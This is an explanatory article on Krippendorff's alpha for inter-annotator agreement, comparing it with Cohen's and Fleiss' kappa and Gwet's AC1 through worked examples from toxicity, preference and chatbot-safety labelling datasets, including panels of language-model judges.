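# Krippendorff's alpha for judging annotator agreement in preference and safety data

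## How Krippendorff's alpha is calculated

Krippendorff's alpha measures how much people who label the same items agree, beyond the agreement that chance would produce. Researchers who build a dataset of labels need such a measure because labels are of little use if they depend on who gave them. When one person marks a comment as toxic, the mark may reflect something in the comment that other readers would also notice, or it may reflect that person's mood or an odd reading of the instructions. Researchers can't tell which from a single label, but they can partly tell by having several people label the same comments independently.

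Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, developed alpha for content analysis, in which trained readers sort newspaper articles, broadcasts and other material into categories. In *Bivariate Agreement Coefficients for Reliability of Data* (1970), he argued that several seemingly unrelated measures of agreement between two raters belonged to one family. Another of his 1970 papers extended the approach to many raters, and his textbook *Content Analysis* (fourth edition, 2019) sets out the full method.

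The method needs a table of items by raters, containing the labels the raters gave. In a toxicity dataset the items are comments, and in a chatbot safety dataset they are often whole conversations. In a preference dataset each item is a pair of answers to the same request, and the label is the rater's choice of the better one. AI developers use preference labels for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they train a reward model on the labels to score answers, then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. If other raters would have chosen differently, the reward model has learned the preferences of one group of raters, or noise.

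Raters can also be AI models. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports alpha for an all-AI panel of judges, and *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) describes adding a language model to a group of human raters and recalculating alpha for the mixed group.

Alpha estimates reliability, the extent to which other raters with the same instructions would produce the same labels. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, distinguishes this from stability (whether one rater repeats their own labels later) and accuracy (whether labels match a trusted standard). High reliability does not guarantee correct labels. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, point out that two witnesses may share a prejudice and both be wrong.

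The estimate also depends on how the labels were collected. Raters have to work separately, follow the same written instructions, and label items that represent the whole dataset. They should also be people whom others could replace. Krippendorff warns that recruiting close acquaintances, or letting raters settle doubtful cases by discussion, inflates agreement without making the labels more reproducible.

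### The formula

Alpha compares two averages:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average disagreement between two labels on the same item. Expected disagreement is the average disagreement between any two labels in the data, even on different items. It is roughly how much raters would disagree if their labels had nothing to do with the items.

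Raters who always match have an observed disagreement of 0 and an alpha of 1. At an alpha of 0, two labels on the same item differ as much as two labels picked at random, so knowing the item doesn't help predict the label. A negative alpha means that raters disagree more than they would by chance. In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, Krippendorff (2011) attributes negative values to sampling error or systematic disagreement. For example, if two raters compare ten pairs of answers and one rater has mixed up the buttons, so that their choices are opposite every time, alpha is −0.9.

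Krippendorff's smallest example shows how far alpha can fall below raw agreement, the share of rater pairs that give an item the same label. Meg and Owen each label ten items 0 or 1, and they match on six, so their raw agreement is 60 percent. But 14 of their 20 labels are 0s, and two labels drawn at random from that set would match 56 percent of the time, so alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.095.

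Alpha therefore depends heavily on how common each label is. If two raters read 100 conversations and call them all safe, except for one conversation that only one rater flags as unsafe, they agree on 99 percent of the items, but alpha is exactly 0. The raters never agreed on an unsafe conversation, so their labels contain no evidence that they can recognise one. Lopsided labels are common in safety work, which is why *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* reports raw agreement alongside alpha.

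### A worked example with missing labels

Krippendorff works through a larger example with four raters, twelve items and labels from 1 to 5. Alpha doesn't depend on which rater gave which label, so listing the labels each item received is enough.

| Item | Labels received | Pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | three 1s | 0 of 3 |
| 2 | three 2s, one 3 | 3 of 6 |
| 3 | four 3s | 0 of 6 |
| 4 | four 3s | 0 of 6 |
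| 5 | four 2s | 0 of 6 |
| 6 | one each of 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 6 of 6 |
| 7 | four 4s | 0 of 6 |
| 8 | three 1s, one 2 | 3 of 6 |
| 9 | four 2s | 0 of 6 |
| 10 | three 5s | 0 of 3 |
| 11 | two 1s | 0 of 1 |
| 12 | one 3 | no pairs |

If all four raters had labeled all twelve items, there would be 48 labels, but seven are missing, which leaves 41. Item 12 has only one label, which can't be paired with another, so it is excluded, leaving 40 labels for the calculation.

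Eight of the eleven remaining items have no mismatches. On item 2, three raters chose 2 and the fourth chose 3, so three of the six possible pairs differ. Item 8 has the same pattern. On item 6, the raters gave four different labels, so all six pairs differ. Krippendorff divides each item's pair counts by the number of labels it received minus one, which is 3 for each of these three items. The mismatches then come to 1 each for items 2 and 8 and 2 for item 6, or 4 in total.

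The division keeps heavily labelled items from dominating. Four labels make six pairs and two labels make one, so without the division an item with four labels would count six times as much as an item with two. With it, the item counts twice as much. The weighted pairs, matching and mismatching, add up to half the number of labels, which is 20. Observed disagreement is the mismatching share of that total, 4 ÷ 20, or 0.200.

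For the expected disagreement only the totals matter: nine 1s, thirteen 2s, ten 3s, five 4s and three 5s. There are 9 × 13 = 117 ways to pair a 1 with a 2, 9 × 10 = 90 ways to pair a 1 with a 3, and so on through all ten combinations of unequal labels. These products sum to 608. Forty labels can form 780 pairs (40 × 39 ÷ 2), so two labels drawn at random would differ in 608 cases out of 780, or 0.779. Alpha is 1 − 0.200 ÷ 0.779 = 0.743. The same calculation fits on one line:

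alpha = 1 − (40 − 1) × 4 ÷ 608 = 0.743

Half of the disagreement comes from item 6. In an article about the *krippendorffsalpha* software package, Hughes (2021) removed the item and got an alpha of 0.86.

Alpha suits crowdsourced data, in which each rater sees only some of the items, because the calculation uses whatever pairs of labels exist. A label that a rater was not asked to give counts as missing. For example, if one rater is assigned to mark animals and another to mark vehicles, *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) does not count the first rater's failure to mark a car as disagreement. *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016) tested alpha on incomplete data by deleting up to half of the labels from simulated datasets of 100 items. On average, the estimates stayed within 1 percent of the true value.

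They deleted labels at random, however, whereas real raters leave gaps for reasons. If raters may skip items and tend to skip the hard ones, too many of the remaining labels come from easy items, and alpha comes out too high. In the twelve-item example above, if three of the four raters had skipped item 6, its one remaining label would have been dropped, like the label on item 12. Alpha would have risen from 0.743 to 0.86 although no rater had become more consistent. Readers can't detect this from alpha alone, and can judge the risk only if the researchers report who labelled what and how many labels are missing, as James (2026) recommends in *Counting on Consensus*.

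### Names, ranks and numbers

So far, every mismatch has counted the same. This suits nominal labels, which are only names, such as "answer A" and "answer B" or the category of harm a request falls under. Many datasets instead use scales, such as from harmless to severe, where a 1 against a 4 is a worse disagreement than a 1 against a 2. Krippendorff accounts for this with a difference function, which assigns each pair of labels a number for how far apart they are. He multiplies every mismatch by that number in both the observed and the expected disagreement.

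For nominal labels, the function is 1 whenever two labels differ. For interval labels, which are evenly spaced numbers, it is the squared difference, so a 1 against a 4 counts as 9. For ordinal labels, which are ranks that may not be evenly spaced, it is calculated by adding the number of labels the raters placed between the two ranks to half the number at each of the two ranks, then squaring the sum. For ranks 1 and 3 in the example, the sum is half of the nine 1s, all thirteen 2s and half of the ten 3s, which is 22.5 before squaring.

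| Level of measurement | Mismatches, weighted | Sum of products, weighted | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 4 | 608 | 0.743 |
| Ordinal | 945.5 | 199,740 | 0.815 |
| Interval | 8.67 | 2,240 | 0.849 |

Each alpha uses the same formula as before, 1 − 39 × mismatches ÷ products. The values rise because when these raters disagreed, their labels were usually close together. On the interval scale, the average squared distance is 2.2 for their mismatches and 3.7 for mismatches between labels drawn at random. If the two averages had been equal, interval alpha would have equaled nominal alpha. Artstein and Poesio describe interval alpha in terms that may be more familiar from statistics, as one minus the ratio of the variance within items to the total variance.

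Hughes lists the plain squared difference, which treats neighbouring ranks as equally far apart, as a function for ordinal labels, but Krippendorff calls it the interval function. "Ordinal alpha" for the twelve items could therefore mean 0.815 or 0.849, depending on whose definition a researcher follows.

Ordinal and nominal alpha can differ widely on the same labels. In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007), five raters judged whether the tone of 40 newspaper articles about a candidate challenging an incumbent suggested a sure loser (0), a somewhat competitive candidate (1), a competitive one (2) or a likely winner (3). Not everyone rated every article, so there were 159 labels out of a possible 200. Alpha was 0.760 when the labels were treated as ordinal and 0.477 when they were treated as nominal.

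About 95 percent of the weighted mismatches in these data were a single step apart, and no article received both a 0 and a 3. The raters roughly agreed on where articles fell on the scale but often differed on the exact category. A researcher ranking articles by tone can therefore rely on the higher alpha, but one counting the articles in the "competitive" category should worry about the lower alpha. An alpha reported without its level of measurement is close to meaningless, and researchers must choose that level based on what the labels mean and how people will use them, not on which level gives the best result.

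### Bootstrap intervals

A different sample of forty articles would have given a somewhat different alpha. Statisticians have no exact formula for how alpha varies from one sample to the next, so researchers estimate the variation by bootstrapping. They draw a new sample from the existing data with replacement, so that some parts appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculate alpha. They repeat this thousands of times. The 95 percent interval is the range that holds the middle 95 percent of the results.

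The news articles yielded 239 pairs of labels. Hayes and Krippendorff made 10,000 random draws of 239 pairs from this set and got an interval for alpha of 0.708 to 0.808. They also estimated about a 95 percent risk that the true alpha is below 0.80 and about a 1 percent risk that it is below 0.70. They prefer checking alpha against a minimum in this way to the usual test of whether agreement exceeds chance, which they consider irrelevant here because labels can easily pass it and still be too inconsistent to use.

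Their interval is probably too narrow. A confusing article produces several mismatches at once, but drawing pairs one at a time treats them as unrelated. Zapf and colleagues tested Krippendorff's procedure on simulated sets of 100 items and found that its 95 percent intervals contained the true value only about 60 percent of the time.

Krippendorff revised the bootstrapping algorithm in 2016. *Krippendorff's alpha bootstrapping implementation* (Krippendorff, 2016), a mailing-list post, explains that one of Hayes's students had noticed odd results with very sparse data. *Bootstrapping Distributions for Krippendorff's Alpha for coding predefined units* (Krippendorff, 2006, revised 2016) sets out the revised procedure, which still draws single pairs. Hughes found that its intervals were also far too narrow, with coverage of 74 percent in one instance.

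Zapf and colleagues and Hughes both resample whole items instead, keeping all the labels on an item together, and their intervals perform much better. For the twelve-item example, Hughes obtains an interval of 0.46 to 1.00. With so few items, the data are consistent with anything from poor reliability to perfect agreement, so the third decimal place in 0.743 means very little.

### How high alpha should be

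Krippendorff's customary minimum for alpha is 0.800. He would allow only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.800, and he advises against using the data when it is lower. By these standards, the labels for the news articles support tentative conclusions when treated as ranks and none when treated as names. Other researchers object to fixed minimums for subjective labels, and Krippendorff himself says the minimum should be higher when a wrong conclusion would do more harm. *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a page in the manual for the text-analysis program ATLAS.ti, summarises his 2019 textbook and calls for stricter criteria where a result could affect or endanger someone's life.

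An alpha of 0.800 means that disagreement within items is one fifth of what chance would produce, and at 0.667 it is one third. The same manual explains 0.800 as meaning that 80 percent of the data is "coded to a degree better than chance", which is misleading because alpha describes the whole table and cannot separate sound labels from those that agree by chance.

A higher minimum alpha also takes more data to confirm. For two raters and four equally common labels, testing at the 5 percent significance level requires 81 codings for a minimum of 0.667 and 139 for a minimum of 0.800, according to ATLAS.ti. More codings are needed when some labels are rarer than others, so a safety dataset with few harmful items needs a considerably larger sample.

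## How alpha differs from Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa

Readers need to know which coefficient a minimum such as 0.800 applies to, because many researchers report a kappa instead of alpha. According to *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024), alpha dominates communication research and Cohen's kappa dominates other fields. Both coefficients, like Scott's pi and Fleiss' kappa, equal 1 − observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement. If the labels are nominal and none are missing, all four have the same observed disagreement and can differ only in expected disagreement.

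Scott's pi dates from 1955 and works for two raters. Jacob Cohen objected that it ignores each rater's own habits, such as a tendency to say "unsafe" more often, and proposed kappa in 1960. In 1971, Joseph Fleiss extended Scott's pi to many raters. He called the result kappa, although it does not generalise Cohen's coefficient.

### Ten items scored three ways

In Krippendorff's smallest example, two raters, Meg and Owen, labelled ten items 0 or 1. They agreed on six, so their observed disagreement is 0.40. Meg used the label 1 twice and Owen used it four times.

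| Coefficient | Expected disagreement | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.440 | 0.091 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.420 | 0.048 |
| Alpha | 2 × 14 × 6 ÷ (20 × 19) = 0.442 | 0.095 |

Cohen's kappa compares a random label of Meg's with a random label of Owen's. Meg says 1 on 20 percent of items and Owen says 0 on 60 percent, so the chance of that mismatch is 0.2 × 0.6, and the chance of the opposite mismatch is 0.8 × 0.4. Fleiss' kappa, which is the same as Scott's pi for two raters, ignores who gave which label. It pools all 20 labels, of which 70 percent are 0s, and compares two random draws from the pool.

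Alpha uses the same pool but doesn't put the first label back before drawing the second. A label therefore never pairs with itself, which would always count as a match, and the expected disagreement comes out slightly higher. When no labels are missing, the two coefficients have an exact relation:

alpha = Fleiss' kappa + (1 − Fleiss' kappa) ÷ number of labels

The number of labels is the total across all raters, here 20, so alpha is 0.048 + 0.952 ÷ 20 = 0.095. With 2,000 labels and the same Fleiss' kappa, alpha would be less than 0.0005 higher than kappa. Researchers can treat the two as equal for large, complete sets of nominal labels.

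The gaps also narrow as agreement improves. In another of Krippendorff's examples, two raters sort twelve items into five categories and agree on nine. Alpha is 0.692, Cohen's kappa is 0.684 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.679.

The exact relation between alpha and Fleiss' kappa does not hold when labels are missing. Gwet (2015), in *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient*, calculated several coefficients for the four-rater, twelve-item example from the previous section. Fleiss' kappa was 0.761, higher than the alpha of 0.743, although the formula would make it lower. This happens because his version of Fleiss' kappa gives every item equal weight, while alpha gives more weight to items with more labels. Conger's kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to many raters, was 0.763. All these values are far inside Gwet's 95 percent interval for alpha, 0.42 to 1, so with so few items the choice of coefficient matters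 much less than the choice of items.

### Raters with different thresholds

Cohen's kappa and alpha can differ when one rater uses a label much more often than the other. Suppose two raters check 100 conversations and agree on 60 of them. In one case, they use the label "unsafe" equally often. In the other, a strict rater uses it 70 times and a lenient rater uses it 30 times.

| | Equally strict | Strict and lenient |
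|---|---|---|
| Both say unsafe | 30 | 30 |
| Both say safe | 30 | 30 |
| Only the first says unsafe | 20 | 40 |
| Only the second says unsafe | 20 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Alpha | 0.204 | 0.204 |

Both pairs of raters match equally often, but Cohen's kappa is higher for the strict and lenient pair. That pair would disagree on 58 percent of conversations by chance, compared with 50 percent for the equally strict pair, so the same 40 mismatches are a smaller share of the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is the same for both pairs because each pair's pooled labels contain 100 "unsafe" and 100 "safe" labels.

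If one rater calls every conversation unsafe and the other calls every one safe, they never agree, yet Cohen's kappa is 0, the value for chance agreement. Alpha is −0.99 in the same case.

Krippendorff criticised kappa in *Reliability in Content Analysis* (2004), and Hayes and Krippendorff repeat the objection that systematic disagreement, which is evidence of unreliability, can inflate kappa. They add that raters in effect get a lower kappa for using each label as often as each other. In their view, a coefficient should be 0 when the labels are unrelated to the items. Cohen's kappa is 0 when the two raters' labels are unrelated to each other, which they consider a matter of association, not reliability.

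Kappa's defenders can reply that the lenient rater never flagged a conversation that the strict one passed. The two may see the same differences between conversations but apply different thresholds, which clearer instructions might fix. In the equally strict pair, each rater flagged conversations that the other passed, which looks more like noise. Kappa therefore suits raters who are not interchangeable, such as a particular moderator and a particular classifier, when a researcher wants to know how closely their judgements are associated once each is allowed its own threshold.

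In most training datasets, however, raters are meant to be interchangeable. Whether a comment is marked toxic depends on which rater receives it, so differences in strictness change the labels just as carelessness does. Alpha or Fleiss' kappa is the better choice for such data. The choice matters less with many raters, because each rater's habits then have little effect on the expected disagreement.

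### Many raters, missing labels and ordered labels

The practical case for alpha is that one formula covers nearly every kind of dataset. The table gives each coefficient in its original form.

| Coefficient | Number of raters | Missing labels | Ordered labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott's pi | Two | No | No |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | No | No |
| Weighted kappa | Two | No | Yes |
| Fleiss' kappa | Two or more | No | No |
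| Alpha | Two or more | Yes | Yes |

In 1968, Cohen introduced weighted kappa, in which the researcher decides how much each kind of mismatch counts. With squared distances as the weights, it is close to interval alpha for two raters, except that its expected disagreement still uses each rater's own label frequencies.

Statisticians have since filled many of the gaps in the table. Gwet describes weighted versions of Fleiss' kappa, and his software accepts missing labels for several coefficients. Researchers with more than two raters often calculate Cohen's kappa for each pair and report the average. Unlike a single alpha, the pairwise values show which rater disagrees most with the others.

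### Rare labels

Like alpha, the kappas can be low even when raters almost always agree. Suppose two raters agree on 96 of 100 conversations. If half of their labels are "unsafe", alpha is 0.92. If they instead agree that 95 conversations are safe and one is unsafe, and disagree on the other four, raw agreement is still 96 percent but alpha is 0.32.

Only six of the 200 labels in this second case are "unsafe", so two labels drawn at random would differ just 5.8 percent of the time. The raters differed 4 percent of the time, which is not much better. Two of the six "unsafe" labels are on the conversation that both raters flagged, so when one rater flags a conversation, the other agrees a third of the time. Alpha is close to this share when a label is rare.

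Alpha also depends on very few items here. If the raters had agreed on one more unsafe conversation and one fewer safe one, alpha would have been 0.48. If they had agreed on no unsafe conversations, it would have been slightly negative. A low alpha on such data may mean that the raters can't recognise unsafe conversations, or only that they saw too few of them.

Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) ran into this problem in *PairPref* when they checked a test of AI assistants that remember users' preferences. Each pair in the test places one request in two situations, and the assistant should follow the remembered preference in only one of them. Two raters independently checked 200 pairs.

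| Question for the raters | Judgements | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the preference guide the answer? | 400 | 99.25% | 0.985 |
| Is the preference still valid? | 400 | 100% | Undefined |
| Is the request natural and answerable? | 400 | 97.75% | −0.010 |
| Is the pair a properly controlled comparison? | 200 | 99.5% | 0.000 |
| Is this candidate reply acceptable? | 1,580 | 87.72% | 0.728 |

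One rater accepted all 200 pairs as properly controlled and the other accepted 199, which gives a kappa of 0. One rater rejected three requests as unanswerable and the other rejected six, with no overlap, so they agreed slightly less often than chance would predict. Both raters judged every preference still valid, so expected disagreement was 0 and the formula would have required dividing by zero.

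Kappa is highest for the question with the most evenly split answers, since the preference was meant to apply in half of the situations. The question about candidate replies has the lowest raw agreement of the five, but its kappa is far higher than those for answerability and controlled comparison. Lu and colleagues conclude that agreement on the dominant label does not show agreement on the exceptions. Alpha would not have helped, because it gives the same results for the two questions with kappas of 0 and −0.010.

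### Gwet's AC1

Kilem Gwet, a statistical consultant, regards such results as a paradox and proposed the coefficient AC1 to avoid it. He argues that the other coefficients treat all the labels as if raters had produced them by chance, when at most a small portion could be guesses. Raters who guess should use the labels about equally often, so lopsided labels suggest little guessing. AC1 therefore has a low chance term when one label dominates.

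With two labels, the chance agreement for AC1 is twice the product of their shares. In the rare-label example, that is 2 × 0.03 × 0.97, or about 6 percent, compared with about 94 percent for alpha. AC1 is 0.96 on this data, while alpha is 0.32. Gwet has also extended AC1 to handle missing labels and, under the name AC2, ordered labels.

Krippendorff replies that data with almost no variation cannot show reliability, because raters who give nearly every item the same label haven't demonstrated that they can tell items apart. The earlier example of 100 conversations with a single flag from one rater supports him. Alpha is 0 in that example, but AC1 is 0.99. Two raters who approved every conversation without reading any would get an AC1 of 1.

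Which side is right depends on what the labels are for. If all mistakes are equally serious, the raters in the rare-label example are doing well, and AC1 reflects that. In safety data, the rare label is usually the reason for collecting the data, and AC1 can be high even when raters don't agree on that label. The best remedy is to have the raters label more items that are likely to be unsafe.

AC1 can still reveal when annotators interpret a label differently. In *CroissantMiner*, Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) had 22 people check dataset descriptions that a language model had extracted from research papers. The checkers marked 83 percent of the extracted entries fully correct, so the researchers reported AC1 alongside alpha. AC1 was 0.96 for whether a dataset is updated live but −0.09 for its publisher. Some checkers took "publisher" to mean the website hosting the data, and others took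 it to mean the publication venue or the authors' institution. An AC1 of 0.93 for an entry that papers rarely document is harder to interpret, because the checkers agreed that the information was absent but might not agree on it when it was present.

### Language models as safety judges

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, from May 2026, reports alpha, pairwise Cohen's kappa and raw agreement together. The researchers asked six language models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3, to judge answers from GPT-4o-mini. Of the 356 requests, 300 concerned advice in regulated fields or automated decisions, such as whether someone should get a loan. The other 56 concerned violence, self-harm, crime and similar topics. For each answer, the judges said yes or no to six questions. They judged the English originals and translations into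 five other languages. The results for English were:

| Question | Advice: raw agreement | Advice: alpha | Overt harm: raw agreement | Overt harm: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the answer safe? | 74% | −0.04 | 92% | 0.60 |
| Is it helpful? | 90% | 0.19 | 90% | 0.78 |
| Is it a refusal? | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95% | 0.90 |
| Does it give enough warnings? | 82% | 0.13 | 81% | 0.52 |
| Does it explain itself? | 77% | 0.54 | 77% | 0.52 |
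| Is it culturally sensitive? | 85% | 0.19 | 54% | 0.03 |

The researchers used alpha to measure agreement across the whole panel of judges and kappa for each pair. They added raw agreement because lopsided labels can make alpha and kappa low or unstable. On helpfulness, the judges agreed 90 percent of the time for both advice and overt-harm requests, but alpha was 0.19 for advice and 0.78 for overt harm. The judges rated nearly all the advice helpful, so they could match often without agreeing on which answers were unhelpful. The researchers count a judgement as reliable only when both raw agreement and alpha are high.

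They also tested whether each judge gave the same verdict on all six language versions of an answer. When judging whether the advice answers were refusals, Gemini and Cohere's Command-A were both consistent about 99.9 percent of the time, but alpha was 0.86 for Gemini and 0.00 for Command-A. Because there were so few refusals, the entire difference came from a handful of answers.

The pairwise results help explain the negative alpha for the safety of advice. Haiku called most of the advice unsafe because it held that a language model should not give it, and it matched the other judges only 45 percent of the time on average across the languages. The other five matched one another about 93 percent of the time, as calculated from the published averages. Removing Haiku would therefore make the panel look much more consistent, but the average kappa among the remaining five is only about 0.07,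 because they mostly agreed that the advice was safe but hardly agreed on which advice was unsafe.

Because Cohen's kappa allows for judges having different thresholds, Haiku's average kappa with the other judges was 0.05, slightly better than chance, even though they agreed on only 45 percent of items. With two possible answers, alpha for the same pairs would average −0.10 or lower.

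## Agreement on toxicity and chatbot safety labels

Toxicity labels have rarely come near Krippendorff's minimum of 0.800. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017), Ross, Rist and colleagues collected and labelled 541 German tweets about the refugee crisis in Europe, with two of six researchers reading each tweet. They knew the published definitions of hate speech, but their alpha was only 0.38.

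They then ran an online survey to test whether a definition would help ordinary internet users agree. Each of 56 people judged 20 tweets, giving 1,120 labels for each of three questions: whether the tweet was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was on a scale from 1 to 6. Twenty-five participants saw Twitter's rule against hateful conduct above every tweet, and the other 31 saw no definition. Alpha was between 0.18 and 0.29 in both groups and on all three questions, and the definition did not consistently raise it.

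Seeing the definition did change people's answers. Those who saw it wanted to ban 33 percent of the tweets, compared with 18 percent for the others, and they gave the same answer on banning as on hate speech in all but 18 of 500 cases. Instructions can evidently shift everyone's answers in one direction without getting people to pick out the same tweets.

Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2017), in *Ex Machina*, got a higher alpha, 0.45, when they paid crowd workers to spot personal attacks in Wikipedia discussions. At least ten workers labelled each of 115,737 comments. The researchers had tried several wordings of the question on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement, and they removed workers who failed test questions. Attacks made up 0.9 percent of a random sample, so they added comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for attacking others, which raised the share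 to 11.7 percent. This probably also raised alpha, which tends to fall when a label is rare.

More recent work with trained raters has reached somewhat higher values. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau hired six students to label texts for the TRuST dataset and trained them in three rounds. Alpha was 0.56 for whether a text was toxic, 0.66 for which social group it targeted and 0.55 for which words made it toxic. The paper lists earlier toxicity values of 0.51 for Social Bias Frames (2020), 0.46 for HateXplain (2021) and 0.64 for ToxiGen (2022). Nearly half of the texts the students labelled were toxic, so a shortage of toxic examples can't explain the 0.56. All of these toxicity values are below 0.667, the minimum Krippendorff requires for even tentative conclusions.

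### Repeating the labelling with another group

Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, argued that fixed minimums are partly at fault. They mainly criticized a 1977 rule of thumb that agreement should exceed 0.6. Such rules suited a time when two graduate students would label a balanced set of items using detailed guidelines. Crowd workers differ far more in culture and training, many tasks are now subjective, and the labels that matter most are often rare. For toxicity, they put typical agreement at 0.2 to 0.4. They also worried that minimums nobody can reach lead researchers to stop reporting agreement, and noted that the creators of the image dataset ImageNet never reported it.

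Their alternative is to have a second group label the same items. They calculate agreement within each group, then agreement across groups, for which every pair of labels consists of one from each group. If raters within a group disagree a lot, agreement across groups will be low as well, so they adjust for this:

normalised agreement = agreement across groups ÷ √(agreement within A × agreement within B)

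A value near 1 means the two groups would produce nearly the same average judgements if each had enough raters. Wong and colleagues tried this on a dataset in which raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur had made four million judgements of facial expressions in videos. They used a generalised form of Cohen's kappa so that the groups could differ in how often they used each label.

| Emotion | Cities | Within first city | Within second city | Across cities | Normalised |
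|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 | 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contemplation | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.90 |

The result for contentment supports their case. Raters in Kuala Lumpur agreed with one another enough to pass the 0.6 minimum, but they did not agree at all with raters in Mexico City about which faces looked content. A researcher who checked only the minimum would have missed this disagreement.

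The "contemplation" label shows how the method could make poor data look acceptable. The normalised value of 0.90 between Mexico City and Budapest suggests an excellent replication, although raters within Mexico City hardly agreed beyond chance. Raters in Kuala Lumpur reached 0.745 on the same videos, so low agreement was not inevitable. Their agreement with the other two cities was only about 0.04, so they may have noticed something the others missed, or they may only have shared a local convention. A researcher who compared only Mexico City with Budapest would have had no reason to investigate further.

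A high normalised value therefore justifies using averages over many raters, but not relying on a dataset with one label per item. For datasets whose labelling nobody has repeated, Wong and colleagues suggest a safer approach, in which people the researchers trust, such as specialists, relabel a random subset at least twice. If crowd workers agree with each other much more than the trusted group does, they may have colluded or followed oversimplified instructions. If they agree much less, the instructions may be unclear, or the crowd may be more diverse.

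### DICES-350 and its 104 raters

Most safety datasets have too few raters per item to separate these possibilities. DICES-350, which Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues published in *DICES Dataset* (2023), is an exception. It contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into giving unsafe answers. The researchers recruited 123 raters in the United States, had each label every conversation, and dropped 19 who had worked suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label. That left 104 raters and 36,400 overall labels.

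Raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, political content and policy violations. A single "yes" made the overall label unsafe, and an "unsure" without any "yes" made it unsure. This rule probably lowers agreement, because one careless "yes" among 16 answers changes the overall label. About 60 percent of the overall labels were safe, 33 percent unsafe and 6 percent unsure.

*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) calculated alpha for these labels within demographic groups. It was 0.160 among women and 0.187 among men, and agreement between women and men was 0.175, so alpha for the whole pool was about 0.17. Two raters judging the same conversation differed about 43 percent of the time, while two labels drawn at random from the whole dataset would differ about 52 percent of the time.

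To measure agreement across groups, they used the method of Wong and colleagues to compare each group's members with everyone outside it. They then divided agreement within the group by agreement across groups. A ratio above 1 means members agree with one another more than with outsiders.

| Group | Raters | Alpha within group | Agreement with outsiders | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.196 |
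| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.262 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.130 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.752 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.540 |
| Multiracial women | 4 | 0.041 | 0.131 | 0.312 |

Asian women agreed with annotators outside their group more than with one another, so their low alpha doesn't indicate that they shared a distinct view of safety. White men had the highest ratio of agreement within their group to agreement with other annotators, and they called conversations safe nearly three times as often as unsafe.

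Differences between such small groups can easily arise by chance. Ordinary significance tests assume independent data, but here each rater contributed 350 labels. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore used permutation tests. They kept every rater's labels in place, shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters, and recalculated the agreement figures many times. A result counts as significant if few of the shuffled datasets produce a result at least as extreme.

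Six of the 20 within-group alphas were significant at the 5 percent level, including all those in the table except the one for multiracial women. The researchers tested each alpha in whichever direction it fell, which raises the false-positive rate to about 10 percent, so about two of the 20 would be significant by chance. After they corrected for the number of tests, none of the within-group alphas remained significant. The only results in the table that did were Latine women's agreement with outsiders and the ratio for White men. The range from 0.073 to 0.238 suggests that groups may differ, but it is weaker evidence of which groups agree most.

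### Whether large pools lower alpha

Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest that alpha may be low here partly because the pool is so large. More raters form many more pairs, which leaves "more disagreements to count". But alpha uses the average disagreement per pair. If all the raters come from the same population, the expected average is the same whether a pool of 104 forms 5,356 pairs per conversation or a pool of three forms three, so extra raters make the estimate steadier without lowering it.

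Their own results don't fit the suggestion either. The 57 women had a higher alpha than the nine Asian women or the four multiracial women. The researchers also analysed a set of social media comments, each rated by only about 24 people, and most of the alphas there were lower still, at around 0.1. A large pool is more likely to lower alpha by bringing in people who hold different views or work less carefully.

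Prabhakaran and colleagues also note that other measures gave much higher values. For example, on average, about 70 percent of raters chose the most popular label for a conversation. That figure is not corrected for chance. Since 60 percent of all labels were "safe", it would have been about 60 percent even if the labels had nothing to do with the conversations.

### What averaging can do

Low agreement between single raters does less damage when researchers use the average of many. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, pointed out that researchers often report alpha for single labels and then train or test systems on averages, which are more reliable because individual errors partly cancel out. A formula from 1910 estimates the gain:

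reliability of the average = k × alpha ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × alpha)

Here k is the number of raters per item. Wong and Paritosh tested the idea on 353 word pairs by collecting 13 similarity ratings for each pair, then repeating the collection. Alpha between the two collections was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of 13, close to the 0.946 the formula gives for those averages.

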